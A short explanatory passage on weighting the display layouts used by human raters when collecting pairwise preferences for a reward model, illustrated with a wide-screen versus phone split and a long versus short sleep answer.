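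The way people use a product can also give a reason for choosing particular weights, which the layouts alone don't provide. Suppose a quarter of users read on wide screens that show an answer in full, and the rest read on phones that show only part of it. If the collector assigns the full page to a quarter of raters and the scrolling panels to the others, the long sleep answer wins 48.75% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the short one slightly higher. These weights are better justified than an even split because they match how people use the product. But they don't correct for the effect of showing two answers together, since raters see both in every layout and most users see only one.
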